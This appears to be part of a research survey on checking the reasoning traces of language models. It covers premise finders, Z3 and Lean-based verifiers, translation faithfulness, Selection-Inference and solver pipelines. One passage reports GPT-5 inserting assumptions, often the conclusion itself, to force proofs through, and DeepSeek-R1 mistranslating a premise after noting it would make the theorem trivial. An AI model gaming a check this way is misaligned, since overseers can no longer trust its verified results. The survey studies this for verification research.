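PARC identifies the premises a step needs, which may differ from those the trace cites. If a trace reads "Ada is a lab member, so she holds a key card", a good premise finder returns both P1 and P2, because the premises must be enough to verify the step. The step then passes even though the trace skipped P2. If the trace had also cited the bicycle, the premise finder would leave it out and the step would still pass. Catching skipped and redundant premises would require comparing the premises PARC finds with those the trace cites.

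Invented facts can pass PARC's logical check, which tests whether a step is consistent with its premises. "Ada knows the door code" is consistent with everything in the context, so a judge who applies the check literally will accept it. *VeryTrace* (2026) is stricter about where premises come from. It rewrites a trace as typed steps, and every premise must be an initial fact, an assumption from the context or an earlier claim. This is close to Creswell and Shanahan's requirement that a trace be connected. The method still depends on the rewriting, which could wrongly list the claim about Ada as an assumption from the context.

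Tracing errors to their source is also harder than the Ada example suggests. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) warns that the first step that looks wrong may come after the step that caused the error. A wrong assumption can seem harmless until a later result contradicts the problem statement.

Some failed solutions contain nothing that looks wrong. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies word problems, 67.1% of failed solutions contain only true equations. One solution multiplies 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never calls for, and does the rest correctly. The paper's detector flagged 12% of solutions that carried out a wrong plan without error, compared with 18.3% of correct solutions. Ling and colleagues describe a similar failure in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, asked how many pennies Melanie has, also converts her quarters into pennies, and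 their checker does not flag the mistake. To find such mistakes, a checker has to compare the solution with the question, as with the invented connections in graph-coloring problems.

### Checking a trace with a solver

PARC relies on a language model's judgment of whether each step is sound. Pei, Du and Jin (2025), in *FoVer*, gave that decision to Z3, a solver, and used a language model only for translation. The model writes a short Python program that states the premises and the conclusion in first-order logic, the notation used earlier for the proof about Ada. Z3 then looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If p stands for all the premises together and q for the conclusion, then

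p entails q if and only if p ∧ ¬q is unsatisfiable,

meaning that no situation makes p true and q false.

For Ada, Z3 receives L(a), ∀x(L(x) → K(x)), ∀x(K(x) → E(x)) and the negated conclusion ¬E(a). The first two statements imply K(a), and the third then implies E(a), which contradicts ¬E(a). No situation satisfies all four, so the conclusion follows. Without the rule that lab members hold a key card, Ada could be a lab member with no card and the other three statements could all be true, so the conclusion does not follow.

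FoVer also tests p ∧ q. If this formula is unsatisfiable, the premises contradict the conclusion, and if both tests are satisfiable, the conclusion is undetermined. Before either test, Z3 confirms that the premises can all be true together. Like the solver-based check in LogicGraph, FoVer cannot detect redundant premises.

The program can also include *common knowledge*, a set of unstated assumptions that the model considers necessary for the conclusion. Pei and colleagues tested FoVer with and without it. These are GPT-4o's results, where the baseline is GPT-4o reasoning step by step or judging the answer directly:

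| Dataset | Baseline | FoVer | FoVer with common knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter | 43.5% | 95.5% | 89.5% |
| FOLIO | 72.4% | 70.4% | 70.9% |
| REVEAL, MuSiQue questions | 55.0% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| REVEAL, StrategyQA questions | 79.2% | 50.8% | 59.2% |

The most impressive result is on ProofWriter, where the task is to solve the puzzle itself rather than check a trace. FOLIO has the same kind of task in more natural language written by people, and the advantage disappears there. Only the REVEAL rows use reasoning that models wrote and people labeled.

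On those, FoVer did much better than direct judgment for MuSiQue questions and much worse for StrategyQA questions. It did worse on StrategyQA mainly because many of the programs failed to run, and Pei and colleagues counted each failure as a wrong answer. With common knowledge, 71.7% of the StrategyQA programs ran, and 82.6% of those gave the right verdict, slightly above the baseline. If FoVer had used GPT-4o's direct judgment whenever a program failed, and that judgment had been as accurate as usual, it would have scored about 82%. The real figure would probably be lower, since answers that are hard to translate may also be hard to judge. StrategyQA answers often contain vague phrases, such as "discovered in Pi", while MuSiQue answers mostly concern specific people, places and dates.

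FoVer's gains came from accepting more of the sound answers. GPT-4o rejected many of them when it judged directly, sometimes because it treated a false fact as a faulty inference.

### Assumptions that the checker adds

Ling and colleagues also let their checker assume common knowledge, such as that November has 30 days. But a checker that is allowed to add assumptions can fill in a premise that the trace skipped, and so fail to flag the omission.

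Suppose a trace gives only P1, that Ada is a lab member, and concludes that she can enter the store room. The translating model might add "lab members can enter the store room" as common knowledge. FoVer rejects a program whose added statements include the conclusion, and Pei and colleagues found no program that did this. The rule about lab members differs from the conclusion, so this safeguard would not reject it. Z3 would then confirm the argument, even though the trace skipped two premises and the translating model invented a third to fill the gap.

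On ProofWriter, adding knowledge reduced the share of GPT-4o's programs that ran from 97.0% to 91.0%, because the puzzles often describe worlds unlike the real one and the added facts contradicted them. An added fact that agrees with the context is more dangerous because it causes no contradiction that would expose it.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) made the added assumptions easier to inspect. The system translates each step into formal logic and uses the Z3 solver to check whether the earlier statements entail it, contradict it or leave it open. If they leave it open, a language model generates premises that would support the step and labels each one as coming from the question, a source document or common sense. A second language-model call can then check whether the premises are acceptable.

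With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45.2% of ProofWriter traces passed the check, compared with 3.3% when the system could not add premises. Of the traces that passed, 94.1% had the right answer, compared with 75.8% of all traces. On biomedical questions the difference was small (84.3% against 81.4%), so passing was weak evidence of a right answer there.

The language-model judge rated 90.5% of the common-sense premises that the system added for ProofWriter as acceptable, but only 77.4% as necessary. By these ratings, the system was adding redundant premises to the traces it was supposed to check. ProofWriter puzzles are also self-contained, so a proof shouldn't need common sense.

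An example in the paper shows how a false step could go undetected. Charlie was born in 2005, and a correct step says that he is at most 18 in 2023. Feng and colleagues say that their system would report "at most 15" as a contradiction. But the formula they give states only that his age is at most 18, which does not rule out his being at most 15. Z3 would therefore neither prove nor refute the step, and the system would look for a premise to support it.

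A stronger model may also defeat a simple safeguard. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had models translate logic problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The models then had to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. GPT-5 added new assumptions in 107 of 909 runs, usually after an earlier attempt had failed. Of the 105 additions the researchers analyzed, 59 assumed the conclusion. The researchers found little sign of such behavior when GPT-5 translated and proved in a single pass, even with prompts designed to encourage it. Proving a conclusion also puts more pressure on a model than checking someone else's trace does.

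LogicGraph's checker avoids the problem by allowing no added assumptions, but it also rejects steps that rest on harmless common knowledge. A checker could instead run both tests, as Pei and colleagues did to compare the two results. If a step passes only with added assumptions, the checker can report it as incomplete and list those assumptions. A reader could then see that one trace relies on the length of November and another on an unsupported claim about lab members.

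### Premise trees for human reviewers

A list of flagged steps is hard to use when a trace has a hundred sentences. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, an interface for people who review such traces. It uses PARC's all-at-once method to find premises and draws the result as a tree. It checks factual claims with web searches and logical steps with Z3, then marks in red the suspected errors and every step that depends on them.

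ReasonDiag makes no allowance for common knowledge. It flags even small logical leaps, and it flags a claim when web sources conflict or don't cover it. As a result, it catches most errors but also flags many correct sentences. Chen and colleagues tested it on 13 traces in which people had labeled 1,171 checkable sentences. Using GPT-5, it found 80.1% of the errors, and 30.6% of its flags were correct. A plain prompt that asked GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong found 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of its flags were correct. The plain prompt had the higher F1, 0.470 against 0.386.

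About 44% of the false alarms came from error propagation. When ReasonDiag misjudged one early step, it also flagged the steps that depended on it, just as a missed P2 would spoil S3 in the Ada example. In one trace with 154 checkable sentences, this cut ReasonDiag's precision to 5%, compared with 56% for the plain prompt.

Chen and colleagues accept this trade-off because a person can follow a cluster of red steps back to its source and dismiss them together, whereas finding an unflagged error means searching the whole trace. The argument is plausible if the tree is easy to read, but some of the 16 people they interviewed said that crossing lines made it hard to follow. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors, but these ratings are opinions and don't establish that people find more errors with the tool than by reading the text.

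One participant examined a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to answer a question about a baseball player's 1977 season from memory. Early in the trace, it gave statistics with the warning that it wasn't sure. Later steps used the same statistics without the warning, although nothing in between had confirmed them. By following the premise links in the tree, the participant could see that the answer rested on a guess.

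### Is the translation faithful?

A solver checks the formulas it receives, so a wrong translation can make a bad step look sound. Kim and colleagues found a case of this with DeepSeek-R1, in a problem with a premise about winning at a place, a conclusion about winning at an event, and no rule to connect them. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, after writing in its reasoning that this "would make the theorem trivial". The proof was valid, and comparing the translation before and after the proof did not reveal the error because it was there from the start.

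One way to look for such errors is to translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then have a solver test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) applied this test to Texas statutes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Rules that still failed after attempts at repair showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. The test can miss an error that survives the round trip. If a model reads "holds a key card" as "owns a key card" and writes "owns" in the English version, the two formal versions will be equivalent despite the error.

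*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses fixed rules to derive the permissible logical readings of an English sentence, then tests whether the model's translation is equivalent to one of them, instead of relying on a model agreeing with itself. If the check is inconclusive, it abstains. This makes its approvals more trustworthy, but only for the kinds of sentence its rules cover.

Most tests of translation start from correct statements, although a checker is meant to find incorrect ones. To test both, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, took 12,784 sound steps from mathematical solutions and had a language model make a small change that invalidated each one. They translated both versions into Lean and used a separate model to search for a proof or a refutation. If the invalid version becomes provable when translated, the translator has made a *silent correction*.

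In one example, a translator called Kimina received an invalid step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5 and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies that equation, so the premises contradicted each other and the false conclusion followed from them. When Kimina translated the original, sound version of the step, it correctly declared x to be a real number.

All four specialized translators that Cornish and colleagues tested made many silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating sound steps, made the most on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training translators to produce correct Lean proofs also teaches them to repair what they translate. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus made far fewer silent corrections, but they are also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialized training.

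The benchmark can prove that a translator is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. A translator that turned every sound step into 0 = 0 and every unsound one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score while discarding the content of every step. The benchmark's changes also mostly affect a step's claim rather than its premises, so the results don't establish how often translators restore a skipped premise. A direct test would delete P2 from a step that uses P1 and P2 to reach the conclusion about Ada's key card, then check whether P2 appears in the translation.

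## Does separating the choice of premises from the inference prevent the errors?

Checking a finished trace doesn't prevent errors. Another approach is to build a system in which some of them can't occur. The best-known example is Selection-Inference, which Creswell and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in May 2022 after testing language models on 50 reasoning tasks. The models handled single steps well but struggled to chain several together. Even the largest, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6% above chance on the multiple-choice logic tasks. Creswell and colleagues therefore divided each problem into single steps, and each step into two calls to a model.

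### The Selection-Inference loop

The system starts with a context C₀ and a question q, and each round t has three parts:

1. *Select.* The model reads the context and the question, and picks a few statements sₜ.
2. *Infer.* In a new call, the model reads only sₜ and writes one new statement iₜ.
3. *Add.* The program adds the new statement to the context, so Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {iₜ}.

After a fixed number of rounds, the program returns the last inference as the answer. For Ada, the first round would select P1 and P2 and infer that she holds a key card. The second round would select that inference and P3 and infer that she can enter the store room.

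The input to the inference call does not include the question. If the selection were P1 and P5, the input would contain only the facts that Ada is a lab member and owns a bicycle. Without any mention of a store room, the call would be unlikely to conclude that she can enter one. *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (2022), from a few months earlier, also hid the goal from the model that draws inferences. It used the goal only to decide which pairs of statements to try first.

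Creswell and colleagues first had the model write its selections as free text, and it often made facts up. The selection prompt includes the question, so the model can write whatever statement would settle it, such as "Ada knows the door code". They fixed this by having the model score the statements in the context instead. The model computes how likely each statement is as the next piece of text, and the program adds the highest-scoring one to the prompt, then repeats the scoring to choose the next. The statement about the door code can't be selected because it isn't in the context.

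The researchers fixed in advance how many statements each selection contained, which could cause other errors. If every selection had two statements, a step that needed three would skip one, and a step that needed one would include a redundant premise.

They tested the system on ten tasks, five from ProofWriter and five from bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories and puzzles. These are the average scores:

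| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 280-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 2.94% | 31.19% |
| Chain of thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Selection-Inference | 58.75% | – |

The 2.94% score is weak evidence about the small model's reasoning, because these tests required an exact match with the correct answer. The same model scored 57.31% when it only had to choose among the options, although guessing also does better in that format. The comparison with chain of thought is more informative, because both methods used the same worked examples. Splitting the steps raised the small model's score by 17 points and put it ahead of a model 40 times its size.

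Some of the traces were never meant to be deductively valid. In one bAbI puzzle, the system has to work out the color of Greg, a lion. It selects the facts that Brian is a lion and Brian is white, infers that lions are often white, and concludes that Greg is white. The steps are connected, but the conclusion is only a reasonable guess.

### Selection by label

Creswell and colleagues also trained a version in which each sentence in the context has a label, such as "sent 2". The selection model writes only labels, and the program looks up the sentences. On ProofWriter, this version scored 78.95%, compared with 57.93% for the version that relied on prompts.

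Selecting premises also proved harder to learn than drawing inferences from them. The inference model passed 99% accuracy after 300 training steps. After 40,000 steps, the selection model chose exactly the right statements more than 80% of the time at most proof depths. It did worst on the early selections of long proofs, which require planning. InstructGPT had the same weakness on PrOntoQA.

Selecting premises by label matters because models can still invent them when selection is their only task. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, models that only had to produce the premises for a syllogistic conclusion included unnecessary premises, omitted necessary ones and fabricated others. They wrote the premises as formulas, so nothing restricted them to the given statements.

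### When to stop, and which step to take

The original system had no way to tell when it had finished. In August 2022, Creswell and Shanahan published a successor that used labels throughout and added a *halter*, a model that decides when to stop. After each inference, the halter gets up to two prompts:

1. The first contains the question and the latest inference, and asks whether the model knows the answer.
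2. If it does, the second contains the inference and the answer options, but not the question, and asks which option matches the inference most closely.

The second prompt makes it hard to answer from memory. The matching option is obvious if the inference is "Ada can enter the store room", but probably none of the options will be close if it is "Ada owns a bicycle". If the halter never reports that it knows the answer, the system returns "Unknown" after a set number of rounds. For ProofWriter's true-or-false questions, which don't reveal the answer by themselves, a single prompt replaced the two.

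The successor also searches among possible traces. A *value function*, here another trained language model, takes the context, the question and a partial trace, and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct, meaning that it is valid and lies on the shortest known proof. The search, called *beam search*, generates several candidate steps, keeps the best few, extends each in several ways and again keeps the best few.

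Creswell and Shanahan compared their system with a *whole-proof model*, which they trained to write an entire proof at once without any restriction on its premises. They gave it the same halter and search. These are the ProofWriter scores by number of steps:

| System | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection-Inference | 98.3% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 38.4% |
| Selection-Inference, search | 99.4% | 98.1% | 92.0% | 63.4% |
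| Whole-proof model | 97.0% | 93.1% | 84.8% | 44.6% |
| Whole-proof model, search | 98.7% | 96.0% | 90.3% | 56.8% |

On five-step problems, separating selection from inference helped only after the researchers added search. Selection-Inference trailed the whole-proof model by 6 points without search and led it by almost 7 points with search. A value function trained on the science questions instead of ProofWriter worked nearly as well, reaching 61.7% on the five-step problems, so what it learned transferred across datasets.

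Most of the failures without search were refusals to answer, which are much safer than invented premises. When Selection-Inference answered a ProofWriter question, it was almost always right at every depth, so it must have returned "Unknown" for roughly 60% of the five-step problems.

### Which part of the design stops invented facts?

On the science questions with distractors, the systems differed greatly in how often they made up facts:

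| System | Correct answers | Problems with made-up facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof + Answer | 7.8% | 60% |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 35.0% | 0% |
| Whole-proof model | 60.3% | 23% |
| Whole-proof model, search | 76.2% | 40% |
| Selection-Inference | 55.9% | 0% |
| Selection-Inference, search | 72.9% | 0% |

Proof + Answer is a poor baseline for the contrast between 60% and 0%, because it was right only 7.8% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The whole-proof model is a fairer comparison. With search, it gave slightly more correct answers than Selection-Inference but made up facts in 40% of problems.

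Search raised the whole-proof model's accuracy by 16 points, but it also raised the rate of made-up facts from 23% to 40%. One likely reason is that the value function's examples of incorrect steps didn't teach it to reject invented statements. Creswell and Shanahan created those examples by replacing a correct premise with a random statement from the same context, so the value function learned to reject statements that were real but irrelevant.

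EntailmentWriter scores 0% in the table even though it writes a whole proof in one pass with the question in view, without separating selection from inference. It does refer to statements by label, so labels alone seem to be enough to keep made-up facts out of the premises. Hiding the question is instead meant to prevent unsupported final inferences like those EntailmentWriter made on ProofWriter.

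How often a model invents facts also depends on the task. On ProofWriter, every system, including those free to write anything, made up facts in at most 4% of problems, apparently because training on self-contained puzzles had taught them to use only the facts in the context. Science questions give a model more opportunity to add facts from its training.

### What the design does not guarantee

Selecting premises by label guarantees a connected trace, apart from occasional formatting failures. These failures probably explain why Selection-Inference made up a fact in 1% of science problems without distractors. A connected trace can still be invalid, because the inference model writes free text. If it receives two unrelated statements, it may draw a nonsensical conclusion. It could also make up the door code as the conclusion of a step, and the trace would still be connected.

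The inference model's accuracy when given the right premises depends on the subject. It was at least 99.9% accurate on ProofWriter, but on the science questions only 64% of its inferences passed an automatic check of similarity in meaning. Some of the rest may be sound inferences in different words, but there is little reason to assume that every step is valid.

The system can also select unnecessary premises. Creswell and Shanahan published the ProofWriter traces that their value function rated highest. The top trace infers "the rabbit needs the rabbit" three times in a row, each time from the same two premises. The next infers "the bald eagle sees the cow" and never uses that conclusion. They attribute the repetition to ProofWriter's own proofs, which often contain repeated steps. The value function may also be poor at detecting an extra premise within a step, since the incorrect examples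 in its training had a premise replaced, not added.

Finally, the method assumes that the context contains everything needed for the answer, which is rarely true outside a benchmark. If P2 were missing, the selection model could choose only from the remaining statements, and the correct answer would be "Unknown". The system usually declined to answer when the researchers removed the facts from ProofWriter puzzles. But for an open question, someone first has to find the relevant statements, and if the search misses P2, that premise is skipped before the reasoning starts.

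### Newer models in the same loop

The 2022 systems used models that are weak by current standards, so their gains may not carry over. In *LogicTree*, He and Roy (2025) ran Selection-Inference with newer models on five sets of logic puzzles. They checked the proofs by hand and counted a proof as correct only if every step leading to the answer was valid.

| Model | Chain of thought | Selection-Inference | LogicTree |
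| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.2% | 55.8% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 70.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6% | 70.6% | 93.2% |

The original loop helped the weakest model and slightly hurt the other two. He and Roy examined GPT-4o's steps on 100 ProofWriter problems and found that many of its selections led to no inference or to one the system had already made. Each round starts from the whole context and doesn't have to build on the previous step, so the system can use all ten rounds without making progress. Their version had no learned value function, and the 2022 results suggest that search would have helped.

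LogicTree, their own system, keeps the separation but makes selection easier, because the model never has to pick a whole combination of facts and rules at once. It starts from one fact and asks a model which rules that fact satisfies, fully or in part. Another call applies one rule at a time. If the rule needs a further fact, a third call looks for it among the given and derived facts. For example, under one rule, anyone who needs and likes the dog also likes the tiger. Starting from "the bald eagle likes the dog", the system finds this rule and then retrieves the missing fact, "the bald eagle needs the dog".

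For Ada, LogicTree might start from P1 and find P2 and P4, since both apply to lab members. P4 leads to the useless conclusion that she attends the Monday meeting. But when LogicTree finds a proof, it works backward from the final step and keeps only the steps that led to it, which would remove the meeting from the proof without penalizing exploration. LogicTree makes about 20 model calls per problem with GPT-4o.

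The hypothesis is included only in the call that compares each new fact with it. He and Roy credit this with preventing invented premises. One of their examples, from a system without this protection, shows why it might help. The hypothesis is that the lion needs the lion, and the context includes a rule that anything kind that sees the rabbit needs the lion. The context also includes the fact that the lion visits the rabbit, but not that it sees the rabbit. The trace adds that the lion sees the rabbit, which is the premise needed to reach the hypothesis.

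The LogicTree paper (He and Roy) reports no invented premises among the system's failed proofs on ProofWriter. With GPT-4o, LogicTree was right on 97% of 600 problems, so there were only about 18 failures. The paper also doesn't test a version of LogicTree that shows the hypothesis to every call. The result could therefore come from withholding the hypothesis, or equally from giving each call one rule and a few facts, which leaves little room for invention.

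Other recent systems separate the two tasks less strictly. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that combine evidence in several languages, includes a baseline with a selector and a reader. Its probability for an answer a and a set of evidence S is

p(a, S | q, C) = p(S | q, C) × p(a | q, S).

The question q appears in both factors, so the reader could answer it from memory even if the evidence is irrelevant. In Selection-Inference, the second factor would be p(i | s), without q.

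*Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) loosens the separation further. Its selector suggests relevant lemmas to a model that writes proofs for Isabelle, a program for building and checking formal proofs, but the model may use others. If the model could use only the suggested lemmas, it could not complete the proof when the selector missed a necessary one. The looser design is sensible when a proof checker can reject a bad step, but would be riskier in ordinary text, where nothing would stop the model from using an invented lemma.

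*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) has the model select rules as it reasons. When the model needs new rules, it writes a special marker. Its internal state at that point serves as a search query over a stored set of rules, and the best matches replace the previous rules in its working memory. As with labels, the rules come from a fixed set, but the model that applies them still has access to the question.

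### Citing premises in a single pass

Many recent methods keep the written form of Selection-Inference and drop the separate calls. In Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, the prompt numbers every sentence and gives worked examples in a notation that resembles code. A step about Ada would look roughly like this:

F(KB("Ada is a lab member"), Rule2) => "Ada holds a key card"

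KB is the list of facts known so far. At each step, the model selects premises, draws an inference and rewrites the list, all in one continuous response.

On ProofWriter, the format raised accuracy over ordinary chain of thought from 57.8% to 78.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 67.4% to 77.1% for GPT-4. On FOLIO, whose problems involve real people and places, it raised GPT-4's accuracy by 7 points but lowered Qwen3-14B's from 74.0% to 65.2%. The researchers explain the drop by saying that ordinary chain of thought had brought in outside facts, such as that the tennis player Novak Djokovic is famous and an athlete. If so, some of the lost accuracy had depended on premises that the context didn't supply.

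In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (2026), the same three researchers measured how confident four small models were at each point in such a trace. The models were least certain when choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule. They were usually confident about the conclusion. This fits the 2022 finding that selection is harder than inference, but part of the uncertainty may arise simply because several premises can be equally legitimate at a given point, and only the search order in the worked examples makes one the expected choice.

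Other formats differ in how precisely a step identifies its premises:

- *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Efficient and Effective LLM Reasoning* (2025) has the model begin each step with its sources, as in "From Step-1 and Query, we know". "Query" covers the whole problem, so a reader can't tell whether a step about Ada used P2 or P5.
- *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) lets the model think freely first. The model then lists its steps, each with an identifier, up to four premises or earlier steps, one conclusion and the rule it applied.
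- *LogicTrack* (2026) asks for the premises, an explanation and a derived fact at each step. Its format also has a place for assumptions, so a model can state an outside fact openly instead of presenting it as given.

Labeling premises doesn't stop a model from inventing them if it can write any label it likes. The proofs in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* sometimes cite labels that don't exist, such as "premise-1" in an argument with no premises. A program can easily catch these by looking up each label. An invented sentence is harder to detect because someone has to compare its meaning with the whole context.

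A label that refers to a real premise can also be misleading. In a single-pass format, the model has the question and every statement in its context, so it can cite P1 and P2 for a conclusion it reached some other way. The think-first format is especially vulnerable to this, because the model may already have chosen an answer before it lists any premises.

### Is it still useful for reasoning models?

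A reasoning model can try a path, detect a problem and go back, which is much of what the halter and the search provided. In He and Roy's tests, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged about 88% without separate modules, 7.6 points below GPT-4o with LogicTree and 16 points above GPT-4o with ordinary chain of thought. LogicTree also had an advantage over o3-mini because its prompts included worked examples from each dataset, while o3-mini's had none.

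Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, put a reasoning model inside the original loop. They compared Selection-Inference with simply asking for the answer on four sets of logic problems:

| Dataset | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, Selection-Inference | DeepSeek-R1, direct | DeepSeek-R1, Selection-Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLD | 53.0% | 51.9% | 77.2% | 83.8% |
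| FOLIO | 72.4% | 66.5% | 75.9% | 85.2% |
| Multi-LogiEval | 71.0% | 84.9% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 94.4% | 100% | 96.0% |

The loop improved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on two datasets, the one where it hurt GPT-4o most clearly and one where it made little difference to GPT-4o. It lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Multi-LogiEval, where GPT-4o gained 14 points. Averaged over the four datasets, the loop changed each model's accuracy by less than one point. These results give no sign that reasoning models need the loop to get right answers.

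Right answers were not the main purpose of the design, though. Zhou and colleagues also assessed the written steps of models given worked examples but no special system. All the steps were valid in only 13.1% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 7.6% of GPT-4o's. Later steps used every intermediate conclusion in 33.8% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, compared with 56.2% of GPT-4o's. These measures are strict, since a solution fails if it has one bad step. Validity was also judged by a smaller language model. Even so, DeepSeek-R1's higher accuracy clearly didn't mean that its written steps were free of errors.

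Zhou and colleagues didn't measure step quality for Selection-Inference, so their results don't show whether it would have produced better traces. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these errors. But the problem hasn't gone away, since Yu and colleagues still treat unsupported premises as a distinct failure of reasoning models in their October 2026 survey.

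For these models, it may make more sense to apply the separation after the reasoning than during it. The model could reason in any form and then write a short proof with labeled premises. A program would look up each label, and a fresh call given only the cited statements would judge whether the conclusion follows. This would keep the protection against invented premises and hide the question from the judge, without making the model search for a proof one blind step at a time. The fresh call could still make mistakes in judging the deduction, which is one reason to give that task to a program that can't make them.

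## Does handing the deduction to a logic solver prevent the errors?

A solver can do more than check finished steps. If it receives the whole problem in formal logic, it can answer the question itself, and the language model doesn't have to draw any inferences. The usual pipeline has three stages:

1. *Translate.* A language model writes the premises and the claim in question as formulas.
2. *Solve.* The solver makes the same two tests as FoVer and returns *entailed*, *contradicted* or *uncertain*.
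3. *Report.* A program or a language model turns the verdict into an answer.

Given the five statements about Ada, the solver would return "entailed" for the claim that she can enter the store room and "uncertain" for the claim that she owns a car.

### Two systems from 2023

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, connected language models to four solvers, including Prover9 and Z3. If a translation failed to run, the system used ordinary chain of thought instead. These are the results for GPT-4, where LogicalDeduction asks for the order of a set of objects and AR-LSAT comes from a law school admission test:

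| Dataset | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

On PrOntoQA, the solver could run every translation into logic, but about one answer in six was wrong. The deduction in these puzzles is easy for a solver, so most of the errors probably came from the translation. On AR-LSAT, the solver could process only a third of the problems.

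Pan and colleagues also returned the solver's error messages to the model so that it could revise its formulas. On FOLIO, the share of translations the solver could run rose to 85.8%, but accuracy on those translations stayed at about 80%. Solvers report malformed formulas but can't detect when a well-formed formula has the wrong meaning, as when GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" in one problem.

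The other system, LogicGuide, lets the model write the proof but limits what it can infer. In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, the model first writes the premises as formulas. For each inference, a theorem prover then lists every conclusion that follows in one step, and the model can write only a conclusion from that list. For Ada, the list would begin with "Ada holds a key card" and "Ada attends the Monday meeting". The model could choose the useless conclusion about the meeting, but it couldn't infer that Ada owns a car.

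LogicGuide raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on ProofWriter from about chance to 80%. Across the models tested, only 1.6% of guided solutions formally derived a wrong answer, usually because the model had left out a "not" when translating the problem into logic. More often, a bad translation left the model unable to prove anything. When no further inference was possible, the guided models declined to answer 78% of the time, while unguided models usually guessed.

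The remaining failures were mostly mistranslations and poor planning. LogicGuide can ensure that a premise has the right grammar, but not that it has the right meaning. If the model wrote "lab members know the door code" as a premise, LogicGuide would accept it.

### CoTu: a small model with a solver

CoTu, the system that Tran and colleagues entered in the EXACT 2026 competition, uses a language model with only 4 billion parameters. For questions about university regulations, half the score depends on citing the right premises. An example from the previous year's dataset, published by Nguyen and colleagues, has five premises. One is that attending all lectures improves a student's chance of passing the final exam, and another is that nobody who fails to submit a research paper passes the course. The question is whether a student who attends every lecture but submits no paper fails the course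 despite the better exam chances. The answer is "yes", and the correct premises to cite are those two.

CoTu processes such a question in five steps:

1. It identifies the type of answer required: multiple choice, yes/no/uncertain or open-ended. It answers "Uncertain" if the question is malformed.
2. The language model writes a Python program that states the premises and the claim in a restricted set of Z3 commands.
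3. The program runs. If it fails, the model sees the error and can try again, at most twice.
4. Z3 tests whether the premises entail or contradict the claim. For multiple choice, it tests each option.
5. An output stage writes the answer, an explanation and the numbers of the supporting premises.

If the main process takes longer than 54 seconds, CoTu uses the most common answer from three faster attempts. It breaks ties in favor of the attempt that cites the fewest premises, which discourages redundant premises but could reward skipping a necessary one. CoTu used this backup for 5 of the 25 regulation questions in the first round and for none after that.

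CoTu had the highest technical score in the final and finished third overall after the judges added marks for presentation. All its errors were on the regulation questions:

| Round | Questions | Wrong answer | Right answer, wrong premises | Points lost on answers | Points lost on premises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 25 | 4 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| Second | 25 | 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
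| Final | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

CoTu gave the right answer but the wrong premises in 10 of its 14 failures in the first round and 3 of its 4 in the final. Tran and colleagues conclude that choosing premises is harder than deduction and that it accounted for most of the points CoTu lost in the first round. The failure counts support this conclusion for those two rounds, but the points do not, because CoTu lost slightly more points to wrong answers than to wrong premises in the first round and about twice as many in the final.

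The difference arises because a wrong answer loses half a point, while a nearly correct citation loses very little. In the final, the three answers with wrong premises had an average premise F1 of at least 0.83. Citing Ada's bicycle along with the three correct premises gives 0.86, so their mistakes may have been similarly small. In the second round, CoTu used a version of the model fine-tuned for the task, and wrong answers outnumbered wrong premises. The questions also changed between rounds, so the improvement may not all come from the new model.

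### Why a correct verdict doesn't identify the premises

As with FoVer, redundant premises don't change the verdict, which is "entailed" for Ada with or without P4 and P5.

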